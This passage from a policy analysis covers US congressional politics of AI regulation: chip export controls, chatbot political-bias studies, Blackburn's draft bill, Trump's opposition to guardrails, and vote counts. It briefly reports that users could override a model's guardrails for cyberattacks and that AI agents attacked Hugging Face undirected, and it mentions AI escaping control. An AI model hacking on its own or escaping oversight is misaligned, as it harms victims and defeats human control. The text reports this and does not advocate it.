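The package challenges Trump less than it might seem. He has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act does not appear to ban the H200 by itself, though The Business Times reports that the act would let Congress block export licenses. A version that lawmakers circulated in November would have permanently banned sales of the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues.

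Hawley and Bannon oppose chip sales to China, but the populists were not the main force behind the legislation. Banks, Mast and Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren led the push, and Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took the majority. None of the three bills would require American companies to test their AI models, so Congress is close to enacting part of Bannon's cutoff without the regulation that was supposed to follow. His least reliable assumption may be that Washington would use the time gained by a cutoff to regulate AI.

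### Safety measures that hawks can support

Some protections against severe harm appeal to China hawks without any argument about AI safety. Securing model weights is the best example. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, an 80,000 Hours podcast transcript, Rob Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make companies fix this before they train more powerful models. A hawk could vote for such a law to stop spies, but it would also be one of the strictest safety rules proposed, since a company with poor security would have to stop training.

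Tracking where advanced chips are could also help safety laws, because it would give a government a better idea of who could train a frontier model. The government would need that information to enforce a domestic limit or a treaty. Wiblin argues that if the United States ever wanted an AI treaty with China, stronger export controls would improve its negotiating position.

The November scandal also encouraged officials who favor regulating AI, according to the Hindustan Times. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, said in the same article that national security gives all sides "cover to deal". This could help a testing bill that its sponsors present as a defense against Chinese hackers.

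A rule written to keep technology from foreigners may do little about other dangers. The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 after reports that users could override its guardrails and use it for cyberattacks. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, any American could have kept using the model, including criminals. A law requiring testing would address the weak guardrails directly.

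### Slowdowns and agreements with Beijing

Hostility to China makes a slowdown much harder to enact. Even Bannon does not want to halt American development, and he expects the permanent regulator to be set up in the time a cutoff provides. If China kept up despite the cutoff, opponents could use his own argument to keep postponing the regulator.

The rivalry also discourages agreements with Beijing. A Chinese AI system that escaped its developers' control could harm Americans as badly as an American one, and US law cannot make a laboratory in China test its models. Bannon prefers a quarantine to the treaty that Bernie Sanders wants. Hawley's 2025 bill would ban AI research with Chinese universities, and as worded, the ban would cover research on keeping AI systems under human control.

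Trump has been more willing than the populists to negotiate with Beijing. For much of 2026 his administration delayed or toned down measures that might upset China, and in November he met President Xi Jinping for the third time that year. He could probably propose an AI agreement with less fear of looking weak than most Republicans would have. He opposes any slowdown, which would limit the terms, but he might accept a narrower agreement, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons.

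Export controls give the United States leverage in such talks only if it is willing to relax some of them in exchange for safety commitments. Bannon's total cutoff would leave it with nothing to offer in return. A ban that Congress has to renew after a fixed period would leave more room to negotiate, because China could offer concessions before each renewal.

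## Complaints of political bias in AI systems

Many conservatives call AI systems "woke", meaning biased toward the left. Some complain only that chatbots' answers lean left, while others accuse the companies of training them to do so. A few also say that AI safety work is a cover for censorship, which turns conservatives' long-standing anger at technology companies against AI safety legislation. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill of March 2026 combined rules on political bias with tests of frontier models. But the bias rules would do little to prevent severe harm, and they could lead some Democrats to vote against the tests.

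### Three versions of the complaint

A chatbot's answers can lean left without anyone planning it, because the text it learns from and the people who rate its answers during training may both lean left. Anyone can look for a lean by asking the chatbot questions.

Proving that a company intended its model's political lean requires other evidence, such as the company's instructions to the model. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, gives three examples of what the White House considers ideological bias. One model changed the race or sex of the Founding Fathers, Vikings and the pope in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made such images for people of other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order attributes the first case to training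 that put diversity ahead of accuracy.

The censorship charge has some basis in how AI companies build their products. They use similar methods, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output, to stop it from insulting a minority and from explaining how to grow a pathogen. Conservatives who remember social media companies removing lawful posts as "harmful" may see an AI company's safety staff as the same kind of censors. Jordan Schachtel of The Dossier makes this argument against Humans First. People who accept his argument have reason to fear a federal testing office even more, because it would give the government a say in what models refuse to discuss.

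None of these complaints is a reason to regulate the hypothetical small company whose model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its owner, who supports Trump, could train the model to answer political questions like a conservative without making it any less dangerous. Someone who regards safety work as censorship might even defend the company against federal testers.

### How far the models lean

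Most measurements of political bias in AI models have found that the models lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reviews several of these measurements. In 2024, a researcher gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 models, and most of the models scored left of center. In another study that year, 76% of 43 models preferred the Democratic presidential candidate. In 2025, the testing company Promptfoo evaluated frontier models on 2,500 political statements. All the models scored left of center, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was the closest to neutral.

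The weakness of such tests is that they were designed for people. A chatbot that picks a left-wing answer on a multiple-choice test may still give a fair account of both sides when someone asks an ordinary question. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found a less uniform result on a more practical task. It had four models write neutral summaries of 1,018 political news reports, then compared the summaries with coverage from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets. Google's Gemini leaned right compared with the other models, and OpenAI's GPT leaned slightly left.

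The best recent evidence comes from *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), in which Stray, Yang and colleagues asked people to judge AI models' answers to political questions. They chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and took 10 questions on each from Reddit, some neutral and some angry. Five models answered in their normal way. The researchers also had GPT argue for each side and write a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. Each of 7,434 Americans then stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue.

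On average, the liberal side approved of the normal answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama more than the conservative side did, but this was not true of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The models' lean varied by issue, and most of them leaned conservative on a few.

Conservatives probably gave the normal answers lower ratings because of what those answers contained, rather than because they distrust AI, since the two sides' approval of GPT's balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. The average results are more reliable than those for any single answer, because only about 19 people rated each answer.

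The complaint that chatbots lean left is therefore mostly accurate, at least for the models available in early 2026. These results can't show whether the companies intended the lean, but they suggest it is fairly easy to correct, since GPT gave balanced answers when simply asked for them. People approved of these answers nearly as much as answers that took their own side, with an average drop of less than 10%. A company could give its model the same instruction without changing the safeguards that stop it from helping with a weapon.

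### The dispute over neutrality

Measuring bias requires a definition of neutrality. Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer as one that gets the highest approval from both sides while keeping their approval as equal as possible. Suppose liberals and conservatives rate three answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The first gets 0.8 from liberals and 0.4 from conservatives, the second gets 0.6 from both, and the third, a refusal to answer, gets 0.2 from both. The second is the neutral answer, because its approval is more equal than the first's and both sides prefer it to the refusal.

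This definition suits questions about values, and the researchers deliberately left out questions of fact. If someone asks who won the 2020 election, the true answer may please one side much more than the other. An AI system that sought equal approval from both sides would have to hedge, which would make it less truthful.

Experts could set the standard instead. For *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals write rules for judging AI answers about the news, then trained AI judges to apply them to about 3,000 prompts. They argue that opinion polls and ratings by ordinary people are a poor standard for news. But conservative populists distrust this kind of authority. The project's source rules, for example, label Al Jazeera as state-controlled but treat NPR as editorially independent, and many on the right would not accept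 that NPR is a fair source.

A law against political bias would have to choose a definition of bias or leave the choice to officials. Tests for dangerous abilities also raise disputes, but people in both parties can agree that a model shouldn't help someone make a nerve agent.

### The 2025 order on federal purchases

When Trump signed the July 2025 order, he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets two conditions. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and indicate uncertainty. They must also be nonpartisan, and developers may not intentionally build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem can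 lose its contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

The order says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models sold to private customers, so it does not make a biased chatbot illegal. Its practical effect depends on *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a December memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. National security systems are exempt.

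The OMB memorandum allows but does not require agencies to ask vendors for the results of political bias tests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates this by reporting that vendors must measure and disclose their models' political bias. The memorandum also sets no score that a model has to reach, and a company can probably comply by handing over documents it already has. Hickok (2026) criticizes the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

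Even weak rules can influence a company that wants government business. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because people disagree about what counts as bias or truth, the order lets the government use contracts to discipline developers whose models favor progressive goals. An agency that disliked a company's politics could demand much more paperwork from it than from a rival.

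The order also suggests a way to get safety tests without a new law. A president who can refuse to buy "woke" models could probably refuse to buy models that have not passed a test for dangerous abilities. The memorandum already allows agencies to ask vendors which outputs their safety filters block, and the answers would help distinguish filters on weapons from filters on political opinions. However, a purchasing rule would not bind companies that do not sell to the government, and the next president could cancel it.

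### Inquiries by state and congressional Republicans

In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because some chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism, though Microsoft's had reportedly declined to give a ranking. Bailey suggested that the companies might be deceiving consumers, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, which the First Amendment makes hard for an official to punish. Florida's attorney general has used that state's office to seek outside approval of OpenAI's safeguards, which would do far more to prevent severe harm than Bailey's demand.

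Jim Jordan of Ohio, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to 16 technology companies in March 2025 to ask for their communications with the Biden administration about restricting what AI systems produce. Officials should not secretly pressure companies to suppress lawful opinions, so the subject deserved attention. But such inquiries can discourage useful cooperation. A company that discusses dangerous answers with government scientists may worry that a later committee will treat its emails as evidence of censorship. A law that defined the purpose of those discussions would protect the company better than an informal arrangement. Jordan will lose the chairmanship in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House.

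### The charge of ideology against Anthropic

Charges of ideology were part of the administration's first dispute with Anthropic in 2026. The company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told federal agencies to stop using its products. The dispute was about limits on military use rather than the models' answers to political questions, so "woke" had come to describe restrictions that a company regards as safety measures.

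The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June partly because of reports that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, whereas the administration had attacked the company in February for insisting on other limits. A Republican who concluded from the February dispute that safeguards are left-wing would have trouble explaining the June restrictions.

### What Blackburn put in her draft

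Blackburn published her draft on March 18, 2026, while she was running for governor of Tennessee. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had been working on it with the White House. The text is Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, and the capital letters of its full title spell TRUMP AMERICA AI. It has 291 pages and 17 titles, and several of them come from other people's proposals:

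| Title | What it would do | Related proposal |
|---|---|---|
| II | Require quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI | Bill by Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner |
| V | Restrict chatbots for minors | Hawley's GUARD Act |
| VI | Have the Energy Department test frontier models | S. 2938, by Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal |
| VII | Make AI companies liable for harm | AI LEAD Act, by Democrat Dick Durbin and Hawley |
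| VIII | Require yearly audits for political bias | None of Hawley's bills |
| XVI | Require neutrality in models that agencies buy | Trump's 2025 order |

The draft includes the testing program and the liability rules that Hawley supports. Title VI closely follows S. 2938, so the Energy Department could not block a model that did badly in the tests. Hawley's bill on hacking by AI agents came later, so the draft doesn't cover it.

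Title VIII would make providers of "high-risk" AI systems hire an independent auditor every year to look for discrimination based on viewpoint or political affiliation. Auditors would have access to all relevant information and systems, and each company would report the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 180 days. According to *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a summary from Blackburn's office, the purpose is to combat a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures".

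The audits might miss the chatbots that conservatives complain about most. Whether a system is high-risk depends on where people use it, and the draft's examples are education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A program that screens job applicants would clearly qualify, but a general chatbot that writes unflattering poems about Trump would qualify only if the FTC decided it posed a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security.

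Title VIII doesn't define viewpoint discrimination. The Blaze, writing about what appears to be the same bill, warned that vague terms could leave the left a loophole. The title also doesn't require a company to correct the bias that an auditor finds. Skipping the audit would break the law, but a company could apparently release a biased system as long as it reported the bias on time.

The draft would also override fewer state laws than its promise of "one rulebook" suggests. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) notes that the draft would not preempt generally applicable law, including laws that address AI. Some titles would override state laws that conflict with them, but the liability title would leave other state laws alone. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) describes this approach as more limited than the White House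 framework published two days later. The draft would therefore do little for Republicans who want to stop states from regulating AI.

### Whether bias rules and safety rules can share a bill

In April, Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office announced that very different groups had endorsed the draft. They included the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode AI and the AI Policy Network, which work on AI risks, as well as Mike Davis's Article III Project and Concerned Women for America. Her office quoted Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network on superintelligence and loss of control. Davis praised the draft for resisting "blue-state speech policing and bias mandates". Neither man mentioned the other's subject. Their support shows that people will back a bill that also serves someone else's cause, at least while it is a draft.

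The bias rules compete with the tests for attention, though not for staff, because the FTC would handle the rules and the Energy Department would handle the tests. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, puts the bias audits and the purchasing rule under their own heading, "Protecting Conservatives". It lists the testing program last under "Protecting Communities", after job reports and data centers. A senator could promote the whole package to conservative voters without mentioning dangerous models, and could give up the tests in negotiations without disappointing many of those voters.

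Winning Democratic votes is a bigger problem. Hawley has Democratic partners for the testing, liability and jobs proposals. But Title XVI would write into federal law that diversity, equity and inclusion is an example of "ideological dogma". Few Democrats could vote for that, and a safety bill will need nearly every Democrat in the next Senate.

Democrats might find an audit for political bias easier to accept, since the wording of Title VIII would protect a Democrat as well as a Republican. They might also like to know whether Musk's chatbot favors his political allies. In return, they would probably ask for audits of racial and sex discrimination. But Davis objects to state rules against "algorithmic discrimination" because he thinks they force AI systems to give false answers, so this bargain could lose the conservatives whom the political bias audits were meant to attract.

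Congress could address the fear of censorship more simply by limiting what the government may test for. The tests in S. 2938 and Title VI would cover "a significant erosion of civil liberties". A Democratic energy secretary might use that phrase to justify testing a model for hate speech, and a Republican one might use it to justify testing for bias against conservatives. The law could confine the tests to specific dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and forbid officials to use them to change how a model discusses politics. The White House framework already asks Congress to stop federal agencies from forcing AI companies to alter content for partisan reasons. Adding that rule to a testing bill would give conservatives who worry about censorship a protection they don't have now, and Democrats could vote for it without endorsing the claim that AI models are woke.

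## Opposition to regulation, loyalty to Trump and the count of votes

Republicans in Congress oppose AI safety legislation mainly because they believe that regulation does more harm than good or because they don't want to defy President Trump, who said in September 2026 that AI needs no guardrails beyond a strong and smart president. From January 2027, Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate on a bill. To override a veto by Trump, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Only two Republican senators are known to have sponsored or cosponsored S. 2938, which would make developers of frontier models take part in federal tests.

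### The free-market case

Harm from a product is easier to see than harm from a rule. Parents can testify before Congress when a chatbot hurts their child, but nobody testifies about a medicine that arrived two years late or a company that never opened. Voters therefore blame officials for approving dangerous products but seldom for delaying useful ones, so a cautious agency will delay too many useful products.

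Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The system cut prediction time from years to hours and lowered the cost of early drug discovery by 30% to 70%. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute told the magazine that AlphaFold exists "because researchers were free to release and iterate on imperfect models in the open".

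Free-market conservatives add that nobody can predict which uses of a new technology will be valuable, and that courts can already punish fraud, negligence and hacking. They also expect an agency to keep its powers long after the reason for them has gone. They think Congress should wait for a specific harm to appear and then pass a narrow law against it. After the September hearing on rogue AI agents, RedState argued that it was "too soon" for heavy liability.

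This case allows for some harm from AI, but it assumes that people can recover from mistakes and learn from them. That is true of mistakes with most products but might not be true of a biological attack. Reason points out that more than 40,000 Americans die in car crashes every year, yet no sensible official would ban cars. That is a good argument against banning AI but a weaker one against testing it, because carmakers have to meet federal safety standards and no single crash can kill a million people.

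The disagreement depends on whether testing would prevent more deaths than the delay would cause. To use invented numbers, suppose a two-month delay for testing holds up a model whose medical discoveries would save 10,000 lives a year. About 1,700 people would die because of the delay. If the tests lower the chance of an attack that would kill a million people by more than about 0.17 percentage points, they save more lives on average than the delay loses. Nobody knows whether real tests would do that much. A free-market conservative takes this uncertainty as a reason to wait before requiring tests, and a supporter of testing replies that an attack could happen before the uncertainty is resolved.

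AlphaFold is also a better example against some bills than others. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act would not have covered it, because its developers used far less computing power than the 10^26 operations at which those bills begin to apply. Barkley was criticizing the AI LEAD Act, which would make companies liable for harm from AI systems of any size. The free-market objection is strongest against rules that broad.

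### The populist reply

Josh Hawley answers that he only wants AI companies to follow the same law as everyone else. "Every corporation in this country that makes a product abides by it," he said at the September hearing, according to Krishnan. Free-market conservatives could accept much of this argument, because if a company keeps the profits from a risky release while strangers pay for the damage, the strangers are in effect subsidizing the company.

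Reason replies that Hawley would surely refuse to hold gun makers liable when a murderer uses their product. This comparison has the same weakness as RedState's getaway car analogy, because no criminal was directing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Reason also weakens its case by repeating the mistaken claim that S. 2938 would let the Energy Department nationalize AI technology.

Hawley makes a more modest case for testing. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he told reporters that he welcomed the administration's decision to do some informal testing already and wanted to "put a little more process around it". This should reassure people who fear a large new bureaucracy, but it also makes the bill sound less urgent, because a Republican could conclude that the informal tests are good enough.

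A harder problem for populists is that they also distrust government. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell wants to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, but Senate leader John Thune worries that this would give the executive branch too much power (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Populists could easily share his worry.

### Trump's rejection of guardrails

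On September 14, two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said that only China was happy about it, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Solender reports that in another post that day, Trump compared the idea of AI destroying humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, which he also considers hoaxes.

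That comparison makes the subject a matter of loyalty, because a Republican who takes the warnings seriously may seem to believe the president's enemies as well as disagree with him about technology.

Trump's position is also quite different from the free-market one. He wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the AI companies, and boasted of stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) describes him as insisting that he alone should have the authority to regulate AI. People who oppose regulation on principle should find that more worrying than a law with fixed limits and a right of appeal. For now, they and Trump's loyalists can oppose the same bills. A bill that also restricted the president's power over AI companies might win some free-market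 votes, but it would give the loyalists another reason to oppose it.

Republican leaders responded to Trump's posts in different ways:

- **John Thune** said the same day that "Congress has a job to do" and that guardrails for frontier models made sense to him. He wanted a "light touch".
- **Thom Tillis** of North Carolina disagreed with the word "hoax". He thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself, after which Congress could turn some of its rules into law.
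- **Ted Cruz** said his commerce committee was working on a possible vote on an AI bill, but he questioned whether the parties could agree.
- **John Barrasso** of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect any proposal to reach a vote.
- **Mike Johnson**, the House Speaker, allowed that "we may need to do something". A day later he said the companies "can self-police".

None of them challenged Trump's leadership on the issue, though Tillis, who was retiring, came closest. Roll Call reported that Republican senators didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on September 15, even though the warnings were dominating the news.

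Thune told Kight a week later that he had spoken privately with Trump, who was "not really dug in". He thought Trump was reacting partly to "paranoia and noise" and would rather have the companies secure their own systems than leave it to Congress or the administration. Thune was seeking support for an AI bill, so he had reason to describe the president as open to persuasion. But his account fits Trump's June order on the voluntary sharing of models with the government, and Trump seems to object more to compulsion than to testing itself.

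### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and Johnson met AI executives behind closed doors, and they signed a statement of safety commitments, which MeriTalk calls the "White House Accord on Superintelligence Joint Commitment on Frontier SI Responsibilities". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term Trump had told federal agencies to use for AI. The Associated Press reported that the heads of six companies signed, and that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

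The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". At the next day's hearing, Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal said that a company could choose to stop being "morally bound". Hawley called for liability instead. Two other Republicans, Joni Ernst of Iowa and Rick Scott of Florida, emphasized competition with China. Krishnan reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

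The accord lets Republicans say they are addressing AI risks without voting for a law. It could also make a law easier to pass later, because Trump has now endorsed outside audits, which safety groups want Congress to require. A Republican could present a bill making the accord's promises compulsory as carrying out the president's policy. Tillis had suggested something similar two weeks earlier, when he said Congress could put some of the industry's rules into law. Trump might still refuse to sign such a bill, but senators could defend voting for it more easily than voting for one Trump had called a hoax.

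### Republican support by subject

Cosponsoring a bill doesn't commit a senator to vote for it, but comparing the number of cosponsors across bills shows which subjects Republicans are willing to be associated with. The table gives the latest available Senate counts.

| Bill | Subject | Cosponsors | Republicans, including the sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kids Online Safety Act | Harm to minors on online platforms | 75 in August 2026 | At least 29 |
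| GUARD Act | Chatbots and minors | 12 in April 2026 | 5 |
| S. 2938 | Federal tests of frontier models | 2 in March 2026 | 2 |
| AI LEAD Act | Liability for harm from AI | 1 in April 2026 | 1 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking by AI agents | 1 in October 2026 | 1 |

S. 2938 had only Blumenthal as a cosponsor until Marsha Blackburn joined in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News. Hawley is the only Republican on the two liability bills. Democrats Dick Durbin and Chris Murphy are his partners, and he and Murphy had introduced the hacking bill by October 1, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Some Democrats have no Republican partner. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* describes a bill on AI risk management from Mark Warner and two other Democrats.

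Hawley and Blumenthal introduced both the GUARD Act and S. 2938 in the autumn of 2025. The GUARD Act began with five cosponsors, only one of them a Republican. By April 2026 it had 12, including Republicans Katie Britt of Alabama, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mike Lee of Utah. S. 2938 gained one cosponsor. With the same sponsors, the difference is probably due mostly to the bills' subjects. The committees may also have contributed, since the GUARD Act went to one that held a vote.

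### The progress of the GUARD Act

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 on April 30, despite what Hawley called a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry" in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves attended the vote. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), an earlier draft would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that might have sexual conversations with minors. Before the vote, the committee softened that provision and limited age checks to companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or emotional support. It also raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offense.

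On May 11, the bill joined the list of measures ready for a Senate vote, and it was still waiting in early August, according to Hinduja (2026) in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*. Republican Blake Moore and Democrat Valerie Foushee had introduced a House version, but it kept the broader wording that the Senate committee had narrowed. Hinduja supports parts of the bill but thinks its definition of a companion could include ordinary AI assistants.

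Republicans who want to protect children can also support several other bills. On August 5 the commerce committee unanimously approved Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which would let parents control their children's use of chatbots through family accounts. EIN Presswire's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor* lists the bill's supporters, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode AI, which campaign for AI safety rules, and the Bull Moose Project, which has accused the AI safety movement of hiring Republicans as cover. These groups agree on this bill even though they disagree strongly about frontier models.

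Even very broad support in the Senate may not be enough for a bill to become law. The Senate passed an earlier Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never passed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The House passed its own version in 2026, but Blackburn called it "toothless" and said the Senate would not accept it. A testing bill with two Republican supporters in the Senate is much further from becoming law.

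### What scorecards of lawmakers measure

Newsweek rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five AI subjects, using votes and public statements. The two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

Similar party averages can hide very different opinions, so they may be less encouraging for a bipartisan safety bill than they seem. If half of a party's members score 1 and the other half score 5, the party's average is 3, the same as a party whose members have no opinion. Newsweek's article gives the averages only for data centers, so it is unclear what "close" means. Congress has also held few votes on AI safety, so the safety ratings must depend largely on statements, and a member who says that AI is dangerous may still oppose mandatory testing.

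Two other attempts to sort lawmakers reached different results. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* found enough material to classify 256 members by their general attitude to the technology, which split strikingly along party lines. The reporter emailed every member to check the classifications but called the method "inherently subjective". *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a human mind can. It used one AI model to search for each member's statements and another to score them. Few members seemed to take such AI seriously, and those who did were spread across the ideological range.

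The three results may be compatible. NOTUS counted Lee as positive about AI partly because he had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure, so its categories reflect the same dispute over construction that divided the parties in Newsweek's ratings. Most members may not have chosen a side on extreme risks yet. If so, there is still room to persuade them, but Trump could do it first.

### Republicans outside the populist camp

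The main House Republicans writing AI safety bills aren't populists. Jay Obernolte of California supported the moratorium on state AI laws before he and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The bill, which had four other cosponsors according to WLRN, would require large developers to publish a plan that includes information on whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that ignored an order to suspend a model could face civil or criminal penalties.

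Trahan said the bill would put responsibility in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security agencies. Populists might prefer this to the classified tests in Hawley's bill. But Obernolte's version would limit what states can do, which many populists oppose. He had not accepted Trahan's later plan to let states pass stricter laws. His hesitation suggests that free-market Republicans may support safety rules mainly in exchange for preemption. If so, a bill that attracts them could lose Hawley's support.

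Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Democrat Ted Lieu on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require shutdown methods, which could include cutting off users, and would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. In November, Moran became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen House members from both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

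Other House Republicans have taken smaller steps. Mike Lawler of New York and Democrat Josh Gottheimer announced a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Russell Fry of South Carolina helped found a caucus for small AI businesses that also wants to work on a federal framework. Members like these don't share Hawley's hostility to the companies, but they could still support a House bill because they want to prevent hacking or give businesses one set of rules.

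### The votes needed from January 2027

CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that Democrats won a 56-seat majority in the Senate, counting independents who sit with them. *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years* (Commander, 2026) reports that they reached 260 seats in the House on December 3, when the Associated Press called a recounted race in Minnesota. Republicans had 173, and two Louisiana seats were going to runoffs on December 12.

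| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 of 173 |

If Democrats won both Louisiana runoffs, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto instead of 30. Either way, an override would be harder in the Senate, because it would need a quarter of the Republicans there, compared with about a sixth in the House.

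The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes. The second assumption may fail, because Cantwell opposes a light approach and also opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. For every Senate Democrat who votes no, another Republican has to vote yes. In the House, a bill could still pass if 42 Democrats voted no.

In 2026, Republican leaders could show loyalty to Trump by never scheduling a vote. Because of the election, Democrats will decide from January which bills reach the floor and will chair the committees, so Republicans who want to stop a bill will more often have to vote against it in public. But Democrats have other priorities for their first 100 days, including health care, the cost of living and investigations of the administration. Some of their incoming committee chairs were also lobbying against a special House committee on AI,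 which could take away part of their authority.

### Senators who might vote for a safety bill

Eight Republican senators have records that make them plausible votes for some kind of AI safety bill. All eight won their current terms in 2022 or 2024, so they didn't have to run in November 2026.

| Senator | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Wrote or cosponsored the testing and liability bills | Would support strong rules, but might reject a bill the industry likes |
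| John Thune, South Dakota | Working on a frontier AI bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar | Would support mild rules |
| Ted Cruz, Texas | Led the Senate push for the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws; helping with Thune's bill | Might support mild rules, but probably wants preemption in return |
| Lisa Murkowski, Alaska | Cosponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium | Will oppose the industry and the White House on AI, at least over state powers |
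| Katie Britt, Alabama | Cosponsored the GUARD Act | Will regulate chatbots |
| James Lankford, Oklahoma | Cosponsored the GUARD Act | Will regulate chatbots |
| Mike Lee, Utah | Cosponsored the GUARD Act; wants easier permits for AI infrastructure | Will regulate chatbots while helping the industry build |
| John Curtis, Utah | Wrote a chatbot safety bill with Democrat Adam Schiff | Will regulate chatbots |

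Curtis introduced his bill in June 2026 to make chatbot companies protect children's safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). He, Britt, Lankford and Lee have shown they will work with Democrats to regulate AI companies. But half of the eight are on the list only because of children's chatbots, and a legislator can vote for the GUARD Act without accepting that AI could cause a catastrophe.

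Marsha Blackburn has a stronger record than most of them, but she ran for governor of Tennessee in 2026, so a cautious count leaves her out. It also leaves out Rand Paul of Kentucky, who helped defeat the moratorium but usually opposes new federal regulation.

A mild bill has the best chance of getting four Republican votes. Thune and Cruz would supply two, and they could probably persuade two colleagues if Trump stayed neutral. Keeping Democratic support would be difficult. Thune told Kight that testing models before release would be voluntary under the bill's current wording, while Democrats wanted it to be mandatory. In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups said they would expect, at a minimum, binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Thune's draft falls short on testing at least, so some safety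 groups might oppose the bill most likely to pass.

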